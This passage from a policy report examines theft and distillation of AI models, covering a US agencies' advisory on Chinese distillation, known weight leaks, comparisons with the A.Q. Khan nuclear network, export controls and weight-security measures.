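Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both American models came out after mid-2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they cannot account for the original R1, which made the company famous. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for download.

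The advisory is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies owe their models mainly to it. NSA, CISA and FBI state that distillation shortened development and cut costs significantly, but do not estimate by how much, and Anthropic's count for DeepSeek was small. A billion tokens is also small compared with the trillions that developers use to train a large model, although well-chosen examples late in training can have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

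It is debatable whether any of this is theft. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale, the deception involved and the breach of American companies' terms of use. A customer who breaks those terms has paid for the answers, and the company still has its model, but it has lost part of its lead.

### What exposed each case

| Case | What changed hands | What the recipient could do with it | What exposed it |
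|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Run and adapt the models at once | Somebody published them |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Run and adapt it at once | Users recognised its answers |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | Designs for data centres | Seek investors; no finished machine is known | Uploads, a sales pitch, then network records |
| Levandowski, about 2016 | Files and experience | Possibly save time on sensors | A supplier's misdirected email, among other clues |
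| Li, 2025 (alleged) | Files on Grok | Nothing that a court has established | Security logs |
| Distillation, from 2024 | A model's answers | Improve a model already in hand | Patterns of use |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Unfinished weights, data and credentials | Unclear | The company's own investigation |

Khan's trade came to light through goods, payments, journeys and, above all, informants and intercepts. Goods played a part in only one of the AI cases, when Waymo saw the drawing of Uber's circuit board by chance. The case shows that a copied design can be recognised once somebody builds from it. Inspectors made the same kind of discovery in 2003, when they recognised Dutch features in Iran's centrifuges.

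A model's habits can be a similar clue to its origin, though a less reliable one. Users identified Mistral's model by its answers. In late 2024 people noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, and many took this as a sign of distillation. But the internet already contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model could have learned to say this without anyone deliberately copying OpenAI.

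Distillation leaves the most ordinary trail because it requires repeated queries to the model, whereas a thief who takes the weights needs to succeed only once. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate, and activity spread over several providers. Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges was conspicuous for much the same reason.

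In most of these cases the owner or its customers noticed first, and the evidence was in private records. In the Khan affair, by contrast, intelligence agencies spied on the sellers for years before they had the *BBC China* stopped. A government today would often learn of a stolen model only if the company noticed the theft and decided to report it.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* considers how a government might detect the theft of a model on its own. In its hypothetical scenario, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful American model, probably with an insider's help, while the developer has paused work to improve its safeguards. The paper suggests that intelligence agencies could pick up talk among foreign officials who know the model exists and want it, or find hints in public sources. A theft is easier to detect once it has happened, but governments can then do far less about it,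 since the only remedy might be an agreement with everyone who holds a copy. Intercepts and public sources also worked against Khan, but the agencies had time to act because one shipload of parts was still at sea, whereas stolen weights can be sent as a file and would probably arrive before an analyst had read the intercept.

If a thief takes only an algorithm, a state has a second chance to detect the theft, because somebody must then train a model with it. The chips and electricity this takes might reveal a large training run, but not whose method the company was using. Even a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft, because rivals in AI often arrive at the same idea separately. If someone carried the algorithm only in memory and the new owner never published the resulting model, outsiders might find no evidence.

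The known cases are also ones that somebody bungled or made public. Ding pitched to investors while Google still employed him, and whoever leaked LLaMA wanted people to have it. A competent state service that stole a model for its own use would do neither, so we can infer little from the known thefts about how many there have been. Similarly, the lack of a seized drawing or disc in the Khan case did not mean that none had crossed a border.

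### Export controls

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed AI models abroad. The requirement was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly concerned chips. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, slightly less than the training run in the worked example above, and made exceptions for companies based in close allies. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it.

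Those four months don't show whether the rule would have worked. It might have discouraged companies from storing weights in badly protected data centres overseas. It would have done little about theft, since thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. It also covered only the finished weights, not the methods for producing them.

China has since proposed further-reaching controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that the draft would apply to running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would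 get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American rule and the Chinese draft both exempt public material, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do, because a government gains nothing by licensing a file that anyone can download. But the exemption covers much more in AI than in nuclear technology, because companies in both countries regularly publish models that Bengio and colleagues estimate are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Each published model also reduces what the controls can usefully protect.

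China's exemption for websites and programming interfaces allows the kind of access that American agencies say Chinese companies used to copy American models. Ending the exemption would restrict ordinary foreign customers, and the ministry has said it wants most AI technology to remain freely exportable. The United States has not blocked such access by law either. Its agencies ask companies to monitor their customers and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their models' answers slightly so that the copies are less useful. Customers whom a company wrongly suspects would also get worse answers.

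### Protecting weights and methods

Security still differs greatly between developers. Bengio and colleagues found that some had promised to protect their weights against organised criminals and disloyal employees, while others had made no public commitment. They doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, and thought that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years. Private companies also lack governments' secret intelligence about who is planning to attack them.

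The size of a large model helps its owner protect it from theft. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that copying them would take longer and be easier to spot. Anthropic did not claim that its new measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The limit does little to protect methods, which take up far less space than weights.

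*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what should come next, with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Trusted channels for reporting incidents ranked second, which makes sense since many of the known cases began with a company's private records. Hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model is running ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights ranked eighth.

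The ranking is based on informed opinion, not on measurements of how well any of these would work. Several of the study's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the advice. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether this interest had shaped the recommendations.

Deterring theft is difficult in practice because a government must first know that a theft has happened and who was behind it. American prosecutors had Ding, his files and his investment pitches, and still failed to prove that he had intentionally worked with a foreign state. Hardware can protect model weights even when no one knows who is trying to steal them, but it can't keep new methods from the people who develop them, who must know them to do their jobs. Gekker and colleagues propose background checks for these people, adapted to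 sensitive AI work.
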